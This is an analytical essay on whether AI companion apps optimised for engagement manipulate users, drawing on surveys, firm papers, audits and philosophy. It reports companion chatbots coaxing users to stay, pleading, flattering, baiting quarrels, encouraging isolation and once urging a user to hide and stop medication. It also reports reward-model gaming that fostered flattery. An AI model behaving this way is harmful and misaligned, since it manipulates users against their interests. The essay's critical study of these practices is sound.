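# Whether designing AI companions to maximise engagement is manipulation

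## Companion systems and the question asked about them

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use repeatedly as a friend, partner or confidant. Such products existed before large language models, which made them far more fluent, and by 2026 many millions of people were talking to one. Their makers often choose a personality, message or feature because it keeps users talking. Critics call this manipulation or exploitation. Others see the products as entertainment that holds its audience as any good entertainment does, or as a comfort to people who have little other company. The two sides disagree partly about how these products affect people and partly about what "manipulation" means.

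### What companions are and who uses them

A companion system, or "companion", is a conversational AI product offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Including products that are only used this way makes the category much broader. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, as long as the bond seems supportive and caring to the human. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users, while the rest use it as a reference tool.

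Other products are designed as companions. Replika gives each user a single partner to name and get to know, while Character.ai offers a large cast of characters to chat with. XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, was an early success. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Frances and Noorily write that companions differ from ordinary chatbots in having names, personalities and memories, and that many apps let users set everything from the voice to whether the character may flirt. Such names and voices are anthropomorphic cues, which are words, voices, images or behaviours that invite people to treat a system as a person.

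Estimates of how many people use companions depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks this down by purpose: 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. A smaller poll in May, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), asked about companion apps instead and found that 35% of adults had tried one and 8% called themselves frequent users. The difference in wording can explain the gap, since someone can role-play with a character every evening without thinking of it as companionship. Even 4% of US adults is around ten million people. Teenagers probably use companions more. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025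 estimate by the charity Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers use them at least a few times a month.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), an Elon University survey, uses a broader definition and counts 27% of online US adults as companion users. It includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, among them romantic chat, company when lonely and amusing oneself. Most of these people were using general assistants (83% had used ChatGPT, 8% Character.ai). Within the group, 31% consider the chatbot a friend. When asked about losing these personal conversations, 24% expected to miss them a lot and 36% not at all. Missing them is weaker than dependence, which means relying on the companion for emotional needs and finding it hard to stop, but 38% also agreed that losing access would be a personal loss,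 according to the center's news release (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Some degree of attachment is therefore common in this group but far from universal.

### How companions earn money

Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026) puts companion app revenue at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users, so the average user now pays more. Digital Today, citing Sensor Tower's figures for worldwide in-app purchases, reports that revenue grew about 30% from the previous quarter, with Zeta, a character-chat app from the Korean firm Scatter Lab, growing fastest.

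Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Frances and Noorily write that most companions are free at first and charge for extras such as voice calls and image generation. Character.ai has tried all three sources, and its bankruptcy in October 2026 put unusually detailed accounts on the public record. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the sworn declaration of its chief executive, Colin Adams. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, but was still losing $8 to $9 million a month. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media on the same declaration, adds that advertising began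 in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and that the firm spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a new owner had won the app with a bid of over $32 million and would keep it running.

Averaged over 12 million users, those sums mean Character.ai took in about 44 cents per user in August, while computing alone cost it about 58 cents per user in an average month. Each extra minute of chat adds to a company's expenses, and it pays off only if the user sees advertisements during it or buys something, or if the habit keeps a subscription alive. The simplest complaint against companion makers, which assumes that every extra minute is profit, is therefore mistaken. A firm that sells advertising has a direct reason to lengthen conversations. A firm that sells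 subscriptions has a reason to prevent cancellations, and its most profitable customer might be someone who stays for years and talks rather little.

### The vocabulary of keeping users

The industry distinguishes engagement from retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in units such as minutes, messages or sessions. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set time, and churn is the share who have left. If 1,000 people install an app on the first of the month and 150 of them are still using it thirty days later, thirty-day retention is 15% and churn is 85%.

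Engagement optimisation means choosing a model, persona, message or feature because it raises measured engagement or retention. A firm might do this by trying two versions on live users and keeping the winner, or by training the chatbot on a score that predicts longer conversations. A firm that improves its companion's memory because users complained of having to repeat themselves has not optimised for engagement in this sense, even if retention then goes up. XiaoIce's makers openly optimised for engagement, as Knox and colleagues point out.

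A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users towards what serves the firm and against what they intended. One example is a subscription that takes one tap to start but a telephone call to cancel. The condition about users' intentions is hard to apply to companions, because people's intentions conflict. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to give up smoking. A user who meant to be asleep by eleven but wants one more reply at midnight is in a similar position. Whether that reply goes against the user's intention depends on which intention counts.

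### Is it manipulation, and is it wrong?

Philosophers have mostly developed their views of manipulation from cases involving two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts with an invented case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use or threaten force. He has ten other tactics available. He could charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or nag her. He could lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she doesn't do what he wants.

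These tactics fall between rational persuasion and coercion. Someone who rationally persuades Tonya gives her reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Someone who coerces her attaches such severe consequences to refusal that nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. Manipulation lies between the two, but it can hardly include everything between them. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview gives the panel almost no evidence about what he is like on an ordinary day, and he coerces nobody, yet few people would say that he manipulates the panel. The same is true of a graphic film about texting while driving, even if it tells drivers nothing new.

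The question of identification is which influences between rational persuasion and coercion are manipulation, and what makes them so. Theorists' answers include hidden influence, trickery, pressure and carelessness about the other person's reasons. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* separates this from the question of evaluation, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. Confusing the two can lead someone to define manipulation as wrongful influence, and then nobody can call a companion manipulative without first deciding that it does wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to such definitions for this reason. He wants words like "manipulation" and "exploitation" to describe facts about a situation, which can then serve as grounds for condemning it. A workable middle course is to define manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that is open to a characteristic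 moral complaint, though the complaint may have a good answer.

There is more than one view of whether manipulation is always wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, guilt-trips her into revealing where it is. On one view, his guilt trip is still wrong to some extent (a *pro tanto* wrong), but the lives he saves outweigh that wrong. If he could get the location without manipulating her, he ought to. On another view, there is only a presumption that manipulation is wrong, and in some settings the presumption lapses entirely. On this view, a footballer's feint is not wrong at all, rather than a small wrong outweighed by the pleasure of the game. The difference matters for companions because a defender might say that a user who opens a role-play app has entered a setting more like a theatre or a game.

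Harm can't be the only reason to think manipulation is wrong, though it is the obvious one. Suppose Tonya decides to leave an abusive partner, wavers, and stays away because Irving plays on her guilt. She is better off, but many people would still prefer that he had found another way. They tend to explain this by her autonomy, her right to run her own life by her own judgement. If they are right, evidence that companions make users happier or lonelier would not by itself settle whether the makers are manipulating them.

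Exploitation is a different charge from manipulation. It means taking unfair or disrespectful advantage of a person or their situation, and it need not involve influencing how anyone thinks. A trader who sells water at a ruinous price to someone dying of thirst can exploit that person while being open about it. The maker of an AI companion might likewise exploit users without manipulating them.

### Who plays Irving?

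Irving is one man with one aim, and he speaks his own lines. With a companion, the candidates for his role are the firm, the model and the character. The firm has staff, revenue targets and plans. Those plans have shaped the model, the trained program that produces the text, and whether it has aims of its own is disputed. The character, whom we can call Luna, gets lonely and has favourite songs within the fiction. When Luna begs a user to stay, the model produces the words, and the firm may have kept the behaviour because it reduced churn.

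A character's aims can differ from those of the firm behind it. A user who asks for a scheming, jealous Luna gets a character who manipulates inside the story, much as Iago manipulates Othello but not the audience. A firm might also use a guileless Luna to pursue an aim that nobody in the story has. In the Elon University survey, 27% of the users with social or emotional uses said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. This impression is fairly common, but the survey can't establish whether the firm, the model or the character wants this, if any of them does.

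Complaints also differ in what they object to. Some are about a single message, which we can judge as we would the same sentence from a friend. Others are about the process that selected the message. Users don't see that process and transcripts don't record it, so the same sentence could have come from a scriptwriter's whim or from a trial on a million people. Still others are about the relationship as a whole, since months of conversation could form a pattern that no single message shows. Knox and colleagues, for instance, point out that companion relationships have no natural end, and that some Replika users feel guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Such guilt need not come from any one thing the companion said.

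### Four test cases

Four constructed cases pull these features apart. Real products mix them.

In *the hook*, a user says she is going to bed, and the companion replies that there is just one more thing. The firm had tested this line against a plain goodnight and kept it because users who received it stayed longer. The companion doesn't act hurt or make threats, and what it goes on to say may even be interesting.

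In *the plea*, the user says the same goodnight and the companion replies that it will suffer if she leaves. It does not matter to the case whether the firm tested the line or the model picked it up from romantic fiction in its training data. Knox and colleagues cite reports of real companions that describe themselves as hurt by, or afraid of, a user's departure.

In *the warm companion*, a firm tried different amounts of warmth, memory and agreement, and settled on the mixture that kept the most users subscribed. The resulting companion remembers a user's sister's name, asks how the interview went, takes the user's side in most things, and wishes her goodnight when she wants to go. No single message is objectionable, so anyone who objects has to object to how the firm selected the mixture or to the relationship.

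*The comparison companion* is just as warm as the warm companion, and someone reading a day's messages could not tell them apart. Its maker charges a flat fee and tunes it on users' later judgements of whether it did them good. The maker still has a reason to retain users, since those who cancel stop paying, and the later judgements can be too generous because people grow fond of the companion. The two companions differ in the standard the firm uses to pick replies. If manipulation depends only on the messages, both companions must be judged alike. Judging them differently requires explaining how a reason the user never sees can change what the firm is doing to her.

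## Engagement optimisation: how it works and what it achieves

A few firms have published enough to show how their criterion for choosing replies shapes a product over time. The most detailed early account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) explains how the firm tuned these chatbots to keep people talking. The figures are outdated because they come from a chatbot built on GPT-J, an old six-billion-parameter model, but the steps the paper describes are still in use.

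### How a firm optimises for engagement

A firm optimising for engagement first chooses a metric. Chai ultimately wanted thirty-day retention, but that takes a month to measure. For everyday work, the team used the average number of messages a user sends in one conversation, which it could measure in about twelve hours. A few very long conversations can distort this average. On 25 October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The team therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

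Next the firm logs what users do. Chai's dataset held 50 million conversation excerpts, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each reply, it recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and any star rating the user gave.

Chai used these records instead of human judges to train a reward model, which predicts a score for a reply. It defined a good reply by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. If a companion sends six replies before the user leaves, the first four are labelled 1 and the last two 0, whatever their content.

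Under this rule, "Sleep well" gets a 0 even if it touched the user, because it is usually the last thing a companion writes in a conversation. A line that prompts two more messages from a user on her way to bed gets a 1. A reward model could therefore learn to prefer such a line to a plain goodnight, even if nobody at the firm had considered how the companion should end conversations at bedtime.

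Chai's chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Generating sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but took four times as much computation. A firm can also use the scores to retrain the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Finally, the firm runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns one group of users to the new version and another to the old one. Chai first compared conversation lengths. If a reward model beat the previous best, the team followed at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days. The firm releases the winning version and uses its conversations as data for the next round.

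### What the method achieved at Chai

Irvine and colleagues report that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and, in a different experiment, raised retention by more than 30%. In the thirty-day test, they compared a chatbot using each of three reward models, trained to predict different things, with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
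|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, while the gap between 25% and 30% could be chance. People who ask for a different reply presumably disliked the one they got, so users seem to have come back because the chatbot annoyed them less often. This is some reassurance for those who think companions keep users by pleasing them, but it is limited because users seldom reject flattery either.

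Engagement also responds to quite mundane things. When the team added one second of delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

### From Chai to Meta

Chai Research has kept optimising for engagement, according to a timeline on its website. In May 2023 it began training its main model to make chat sessions less likely to end. It reports a 20% gain in engagement from a new training method in March 2024 and another 15% in March 2025. In November 2025 it started work on much larger models "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime", and it says both rose by 25% the next month. The timeline gives no test data for these claims.

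Testing has also become faster. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter that interviewed Chai's founder, reports that the firm cut its test cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours and deploys over 100 models a week. A four-hour test can measure time spent, but not who comes back after a month. In its 2024 paper *Blending Is All You Need*, Chai adopted average time per visiting user as its measure of engagement, alongside retention. Such fast testing probably pushes a firm towards whatever raises engagement within a few hours.

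The fullest recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters. The stated goal was to improve engagement "breadth", the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged at all, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Meta gave each new version to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% on the old version. Of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024, seven did better than their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

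Meta used a different training signal from Chai's. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each reply a score *r*. The predicted chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so if A scores one point more than B, the chance is 73%. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies. It used data on whether real users replied within ten minutes or gave a thumbs-up only to help pick training examples.

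Nie and colleagues had found such user signals too easy to game. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs learns to flatter. Two popular signals therefore conflict when a user says goodbye, because training on continued conversation penalises the warm goodnight that training on thumbs rewards.

Even the annotators' preferences became an unreliable guide when Meta optimised for them too heavily. For the twelfth version, the reward model rated the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high figure. In the live test, however, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model without appealing more to users, and the team afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning. Optimising for engagement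 can therefore fail to increase it. None of the paper's metrics measures whether the people who talked more were better off.

### Why selecting on use selects for more than value

An invented example shows why this omission matters. Suppose the minutes a user spends with a companion each day are of two kinds. Value, *V*, is time she spends because the conversation gives her something she wants on reflection. Pull, *P*, is extra time that gives her nothing she wants on reflection, such as ten minutes waiting for a secret the companion has promised to tell. The firm can log only the total, *E* = *V* + *P*.

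It has 100,000 users and tries two styles of reply, each on a random half of them.

| Minutes per user per day | Plain style | Teasing style |
|---|---|---|
| Value (*V*) | 24 | 22 |
| Pull (*P*) | 2 | 8 |
| Logged engagement (*E*) | 26 | 30 |

People given the teasing style spend an average of four more minutes a day in the app than those given the plain style. With 50,000 people in each group, this can't plausibly be luck. If daily use typically varies by an hour from person to person, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 minutes. So the firm gives everyone the teasing style, and nobody there needs to know that pull exists to make that decision. Compared with the plain style, the change adds 600,000 minutes of pull a day across the firm's 100,000 users and removes 200,000 minutes of value, a net increase of 400,000 minutes in the app.

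The same procedure can also do good. A third style with 30 minutes of value and 2 of pull would beat both of the others, and the firm would ship it for exactly the same reason. Selecting on the sum selects for both components, and how much of each the firm gets depends on how much each varies among the styles it tries. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, pull's expected share of a winner's lead is

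σ*P*² / (σ*V*² + σ*P*²),

where σ*V* and σ*P* are the standard deviations of value and pull across the candidate styles. Say value varies by 2 minutes and pull by 4. Pull's share is then 16/20, so a style that beats the average by five minutes owes about four of them to pull. Swap the two figures and it owes about one. A firm that has already made the obvious improvements in quality may find that pull is what still varies, but neither Chai's published tests nor Meta's can separate the two.

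Some developers argue that engagement is a good enough stand-in for value. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI tunes the instructions for Ash, its mental health chatbot. The main metric is how many users return the next day. Before release, clinicians review each version, and the firm excludes any that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. The paper defends this metric partly on practical grounds, since few people fill in clinical questionnaires while apps log every return automatically. It also cites a finding that Ash users who engage more improve more on a standard depression questionnaire.

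That finding is relevant but weaker than it looks. People who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app. Even if use does help, the association was measured before the firm optimised for use, and extra use driven by the app's pull may not bring the same benefit. In the invented example, users of the plain style who engage more could also get more value, yet switching to the teasing style could raise engagement without raising value. The checks for safety and sycophancy are a better safeguard because they can reject a version that users return to for bad reasons, at least when the checks cover those reasons.

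### An audit of five companion apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined prices, menus and notifications as well as replies in Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. They listed more than 130 apps and selected the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters.

The audit, a snapshot from November 2025, had three rounds. In each, one researcher followed a script. In the first, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, the researcher tried every feature available without a subscription and exchanged a few messages. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, used the paid features and then cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would send. Two team members independently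 annotated the recordings of each app from the second and third rounds, then compared notes.

The team counted as a dark pattern any interface that alters choices or information to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of what the designer intended or what the user meant to do. A feature can qualify even if nobody planned or tested it. The team found 276 dark patterns, along with 171 instances of human-like presentation and 32 of erotic or objectifying content.

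| App | Dark patterns | Human-like presentation | Erotic or objectifying content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 0 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 2 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 4 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 2 |

These totals don't show which apps are worst, because an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern, and a small grey "no" button counts as much as a slot machine. Some judgements were also hard. The annotators disagreed 12% of the time on patterns that fitted none of the standard categories, for example over whether a character's thanks after a purchase should count.

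Characters across the apps expressed attachment, vulnerability and longing from the first conversation, and some proposed going for coffee or a walk. Replika shows its character living in a furnished room and keeping a diary of what it "did" while the user was away. Some entries seem to invite users to disclose more about themselves. Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities. Linky also lets people message each other, and the researchers could not always tell whether a message came from a human or an AI character.

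All five apps tried to bring absent users back by sending notifications or having the character express worry. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it to users for switching notifications on. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. When the researcher said they intended to unsubscribe, most of the apps' characters expressed sadness or asked why. An earlier study of companions' farewells had found much the same.

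Linky accounted for three quarters of the erotic content. Both Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised images on their opening screens, whether or not users were looking for them. Such content began to appear before the researchers stated any preference, though registering as a man who wanted to talk to female characters may have affected what they saw later. They regard the sexualised content as a tactic for raising engagement, but they did not have access to the ranking systems that select what users see.

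Payment screens typically had a large subscribe button and a small "X" for declining. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting the reward saw the offer again. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen advertisement every time users opened a chat. Much of this is familiar from mobile games, but other designs depend on the user's relationship with the character. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then asks them to upgrade when they tap to read those memories. Replika places the character's image behind the subscription offer and has the character express pleasure when the user buys it something.

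Rauh and colleagues observed what a new user encounters over a short time and did not measure how people respond, but they compared their findings with 13,984 reviews from Google's app store. Technical faults were the most common complaint, and human-likeness came up more often in praise than in criticism. This counts against treating every anthropomorphic cue as something done to users against their wishes. It doesn't show that the design is harmless, since people can enjoy what makes them dependent.

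### Taxonomies of chatbot dark patterns

Other researchers have classified what chatbots write. Rauh and colleagues review several such efforts, including one by Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek that found interfaces being "pushy", "mothering" and "passive-aggressive", and another that sorts harmful companion behaviour from conversations posted on Reddit. The most relevant to companions is by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. They define these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and against their own. They name seven types:

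- **Endless coaxing** keeps the conversation going with further questions and offers. One user wrote that her curfew was nine o'clock, and the companion answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.
- **Soliciting care** presents the companion as needing comfort or help.
- **Excessive validation** praises or agrees with the user beyond what is warranted. One companion recast a user's habit of giving up easily as a strength, and she came to see it that way.
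- **Manufactured intimacy** treats ordinary remarks as brave confessions, or offers invented confessions in return.
- **Baiting** starts a quarrel, for instance by accusing the user of not really loving the companion.
- **Isolation** encourages the user to rely on the companion instead of other people.
- **Gaslighting** makes users doubt their own judgement. A character told one user to stop taking prescribed medication and hide it from her parents.

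The hook is an example of endless coaxing, and the plea is an example of soliciting care. The warm companion is harder to classify because it takes the user's side in most things, and its defenders and critics would disagree about how much agreement is excessive.

The examples come from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.ai personas. They show that these things happen, but not how often. Some are also less serious than their labels suggest. Hiniker and colleagues list "I'm here to listen and support you" under isolation, but a friend might say the same. The message becomes isolating only alongside something else, such as a claim that the user's family won't understand.

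They also suggest how a firm could profit from each type. One user reported that arguments quickly used up the free message limit, "and then you have to pay". That gives the firm a possible motive for baiting but doesn't show that it acted on it. Hiniker and colleagues would ban optimising for engagement or attachment because they expect it to reward clinginess, baiting and false intimacy. The worked example supports a more conditional prediction, that optimisation rewards these behaviours if they raise use and nothing else the firm could try raises it more.

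### Measuring engagement and training on it

A companion may act clingy because a firm trained it on engagement, because a designer copied a mobile game, or because the underlying model was trained on a lot of romantic fiction. Observing the product from outside rarely shows which of these is the cause. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) goes further than most audits by inferring, from real conversations with vulnerable users, the reward function (the scoring rule) that would best explain how each chatbot responds. One exploratory result is that Replika offers more advice to users who are strongly attached to it. The inferred rule describes a chatbot's replies, but quite different training could have produced the same replies.

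The public evidence therefore differs a lot from firm to firm. It is strongest for Chai, which says it trained on users' behaviour to keep them talking. Meta used engagement to judge finished versions and trained mainly on annotators' opinions of what was engaging. Slingshot AI uses next-day return to choose between sets of instructions. Character.ai's sworn figure for daily use proves that the firm measured engagement, but not that it trained on it. Rauh and colleagues document features that encourage use and spending in the five audited apps. It would be surprising if the apps' makers had never tested any of these features, but the audit can't establish that they did.

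A critic can object to the plea using only the transcript, but needs evidence about the firm to object to how it tuned a warm companion.

### How much people use companions, and whether it pays

Nearly all usage figures come from the companies themselves. The 120 minutes a day in Character.ai's sworn declaration is an average over active users, so it excludes people who have stopped using the app. An app can raise such an average by losing its casual users, and the same is true of Meta's measure of depth. Promotional figures need more caution. Irvine and colleagues wrote in early 2023 that Chai had "millions of daily users", but the company's own timeline gives 500,000 in October 2023 and just over a million in January 2025.

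Retention figures are scarcer, and Chai and Meta published only relative gains. If 10 of every 100 new users would have remained after thirty days, a 30% improvement means 13 remain and 87 still leave. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that Character.ai holds data on an estimated 21 million users, compared with about 12 million monthly users, which suggests that millions had stopped using it. Some newer products do better. Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* reports that Bside, a game launched on phones in March 2026, kept more than twice the benchmark share of players after one day and comfortably beat the benchmark after seven. Its players dress a character, give it presents and collect memories of its adventures, and the designers kept chat in the background. Habit and accumulated history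 can evidently bring people back without clever messages at bedtime.

Heavy use does not guarantee a profit either. In bankruptcy papers quoted by Bot Mutiny, Character.ai said it had "a large and engaged user base" and blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that several families had sued over the deaths or self-harm of their teenage children. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) stresses that heavy use itself added to the company's costs.

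Character.ai's bankruptcy is good evidence that engagement alone can't sustain a business. It doesn't show whether the company was trying to maximise engagement, since companies often pursue growth at a loss in the hope of earning money from their users later. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that the company had already made its product worse to try to raise income and was still spending more than it earned. Chai, which has been open about optimising for engagement since 2023, reports annual revenue of $70 million in 2026. It may not be profitable, because it runs some 5,000 graphics processors to earn that revenue, but it gives investors and rivals at least one example of a growing company to follow.

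## Hidden influence

Chai's users never see the replies that its reward model rejects. Some philosophers would look for manipulation in this selection, because they define manipulation as influence that its target can't see. The best-known account of this kind for digital products is *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). It discusses targeted advertising, election campaigns and the Uber app, but applies to companions with little change.

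### The definition and its link to autonomy

On this account, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and, in the words of a shorter paper by the same three authors, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), "couldn't easily become aware of" it if she tried to work out what was affecting her. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias, a fear or a low mood, and are more effective when they can target one person's particular weakness. But influence only has to be deliberately hidden to count as manipulation.

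Two examples show why Susser and colleagues define manipulation by hiddenness rather than bad results. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends, who would feel better about their own drinking if you joined in, parade fine martinis in front of you until you have one. Another group, who know that you worry about your weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated you, although they left you better off. You could see what the first group were doing and take it into account, but you didn't know about the second group's plan.

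This also explains how manipulation threatens autonomy. An autonomous person can deliberate competently and can, on reflection, endorse her reasons as her own. Someone under a hidden influence deliberates without a fact she would want to consider, and she can't endorse a reason that she doesn't know is moving her. The harm is to how she decides, so it remains even if she decides well. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a published reply, objects that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show that a technology reduces autonomy. That is fair about people's lives as a whole. One covert nudge at bedtime needn't make a user less able to run her life, but she can still complain about its effect on that decision.

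Susser and colleagues think digital products are well suited to hidden influence for three reasons. Firms can record people's weaknesses cheaply, an interface can adapt to each person, and people stop noticing technology they use every day, much as they forget they are wearing glasses. These reasons apply strongly to companions. Users tell a companion about worries that an advertiser would have to infer, and the companion can adapt with every reply. Users also stop noticing the firm, because their attention is on the companion.

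On this account, not every attempt to keep people online is manipulative. When Uber drivers tried to log off, Uber sometimes told them that demand was high and urged "don't stop now", or said they were $10 short of an arbitrary sum. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative, because Uber neither hid them nor tailored them much to individual drivers. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the sums to a driver's unpaid bills.

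### When only the intention is hidden

People can notice an influence without knowing its purpose. The philosopher Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, sets a weaker condition, requiring only that the manipulator's methods obscure the intention and make it deniable. One of Whitfield's examples is a lobbying group whose marketing looks like a utility bill. The recipient knows she is reading a letter, but its appearance misleads her about what the sender wants.

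This variant fits companions well, since users notice every message. When Luna says there is just one more thing, she appears to want to tell the user something, while the firm wants a longer session. The firm can easily deny this motive, because a chatty character might have said the same thing. But Whitfield also requires the manipulator to be trying to move someone away from what the manipulator believes is that person's will. A user who has said goodnight has made her will clear. A firm that tunes its companion for long subscriptions may not meet the condition, because a subscriber who has never mentioned leaving hasn't made clear what she wants.

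### The argument from undisclosed objectives

A critic of companions can use the account to argue as follows:

1. Users know that they are talking to software.
2. They do not know which replies the firm selected for retention.
3. They could not easily find out.
4. Therefore the firm's influence on them is hidden.

Critics can grant that users know they are talking to software. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says her team's research finds very few users who are unaware of this (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast report). Apps such as Linky, where both people and AI characters send messages, are an exception.

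Users also don't know which replies the firm selected for user retention. Where a reward model picks every reply, they would have to see the rejected candidates to know what difference the model made. They may still have a general idea of what is happening, like the people in the Elon University survey who felt that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. That feeling falls short of knowing that a firm scores replies by how long people stay, which the survey didn't ask about.

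How easily users could find out about the influence depends on the firm. Chai and Meta have published their methods, so a determined user could learn the objective in an afternoon, but not what her own companion would have said without it. Most firms publish much less. Asking the companion doesn't help, because the model normally has no record of the tests that shaped it, so its answer is just another generated reply.

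The weak point is the step from these premises to the conclusion. Suppose a firm buys faster servers because, as Chai found, delays shorten conversations. Its users know they are talking to software, but they don't know that the firm chose the speed to keep them talking, and they couldn't easily find out. Yet hardly anyone would call fast servers manipulative. Klenk makes a similar point in *(Online) Manipulation* with the example of a nurse who assists at your operation, who affects you without your noticing but isn't hiding anything.

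Susser and colleagues can deal with the servers by using their answer to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is unclear what a person must know for an influence to count as open. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, might also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because people normally act on reliable assumptions, and smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. They count an influence as hidden if it undermines such an assumption. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to order the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

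The argument against companions therefore needs another premise, that selecting replies for retention undermines something users reasonably assume. Fast servers don't, since everyone expects firms to make apps pleasant to use. A defender of companions will say that everyone also knows firms design apps to hold their attention. The Uber verdict supports this defence, but another of Susser and colleagues' cases counts against it. In 2017 a newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers with advertisements when they felt worthless or insecure. Facebook denied doing this. Teenagers know that advertisements exist to sell things, but few would have known why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment. Susser and colleagues call the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt".

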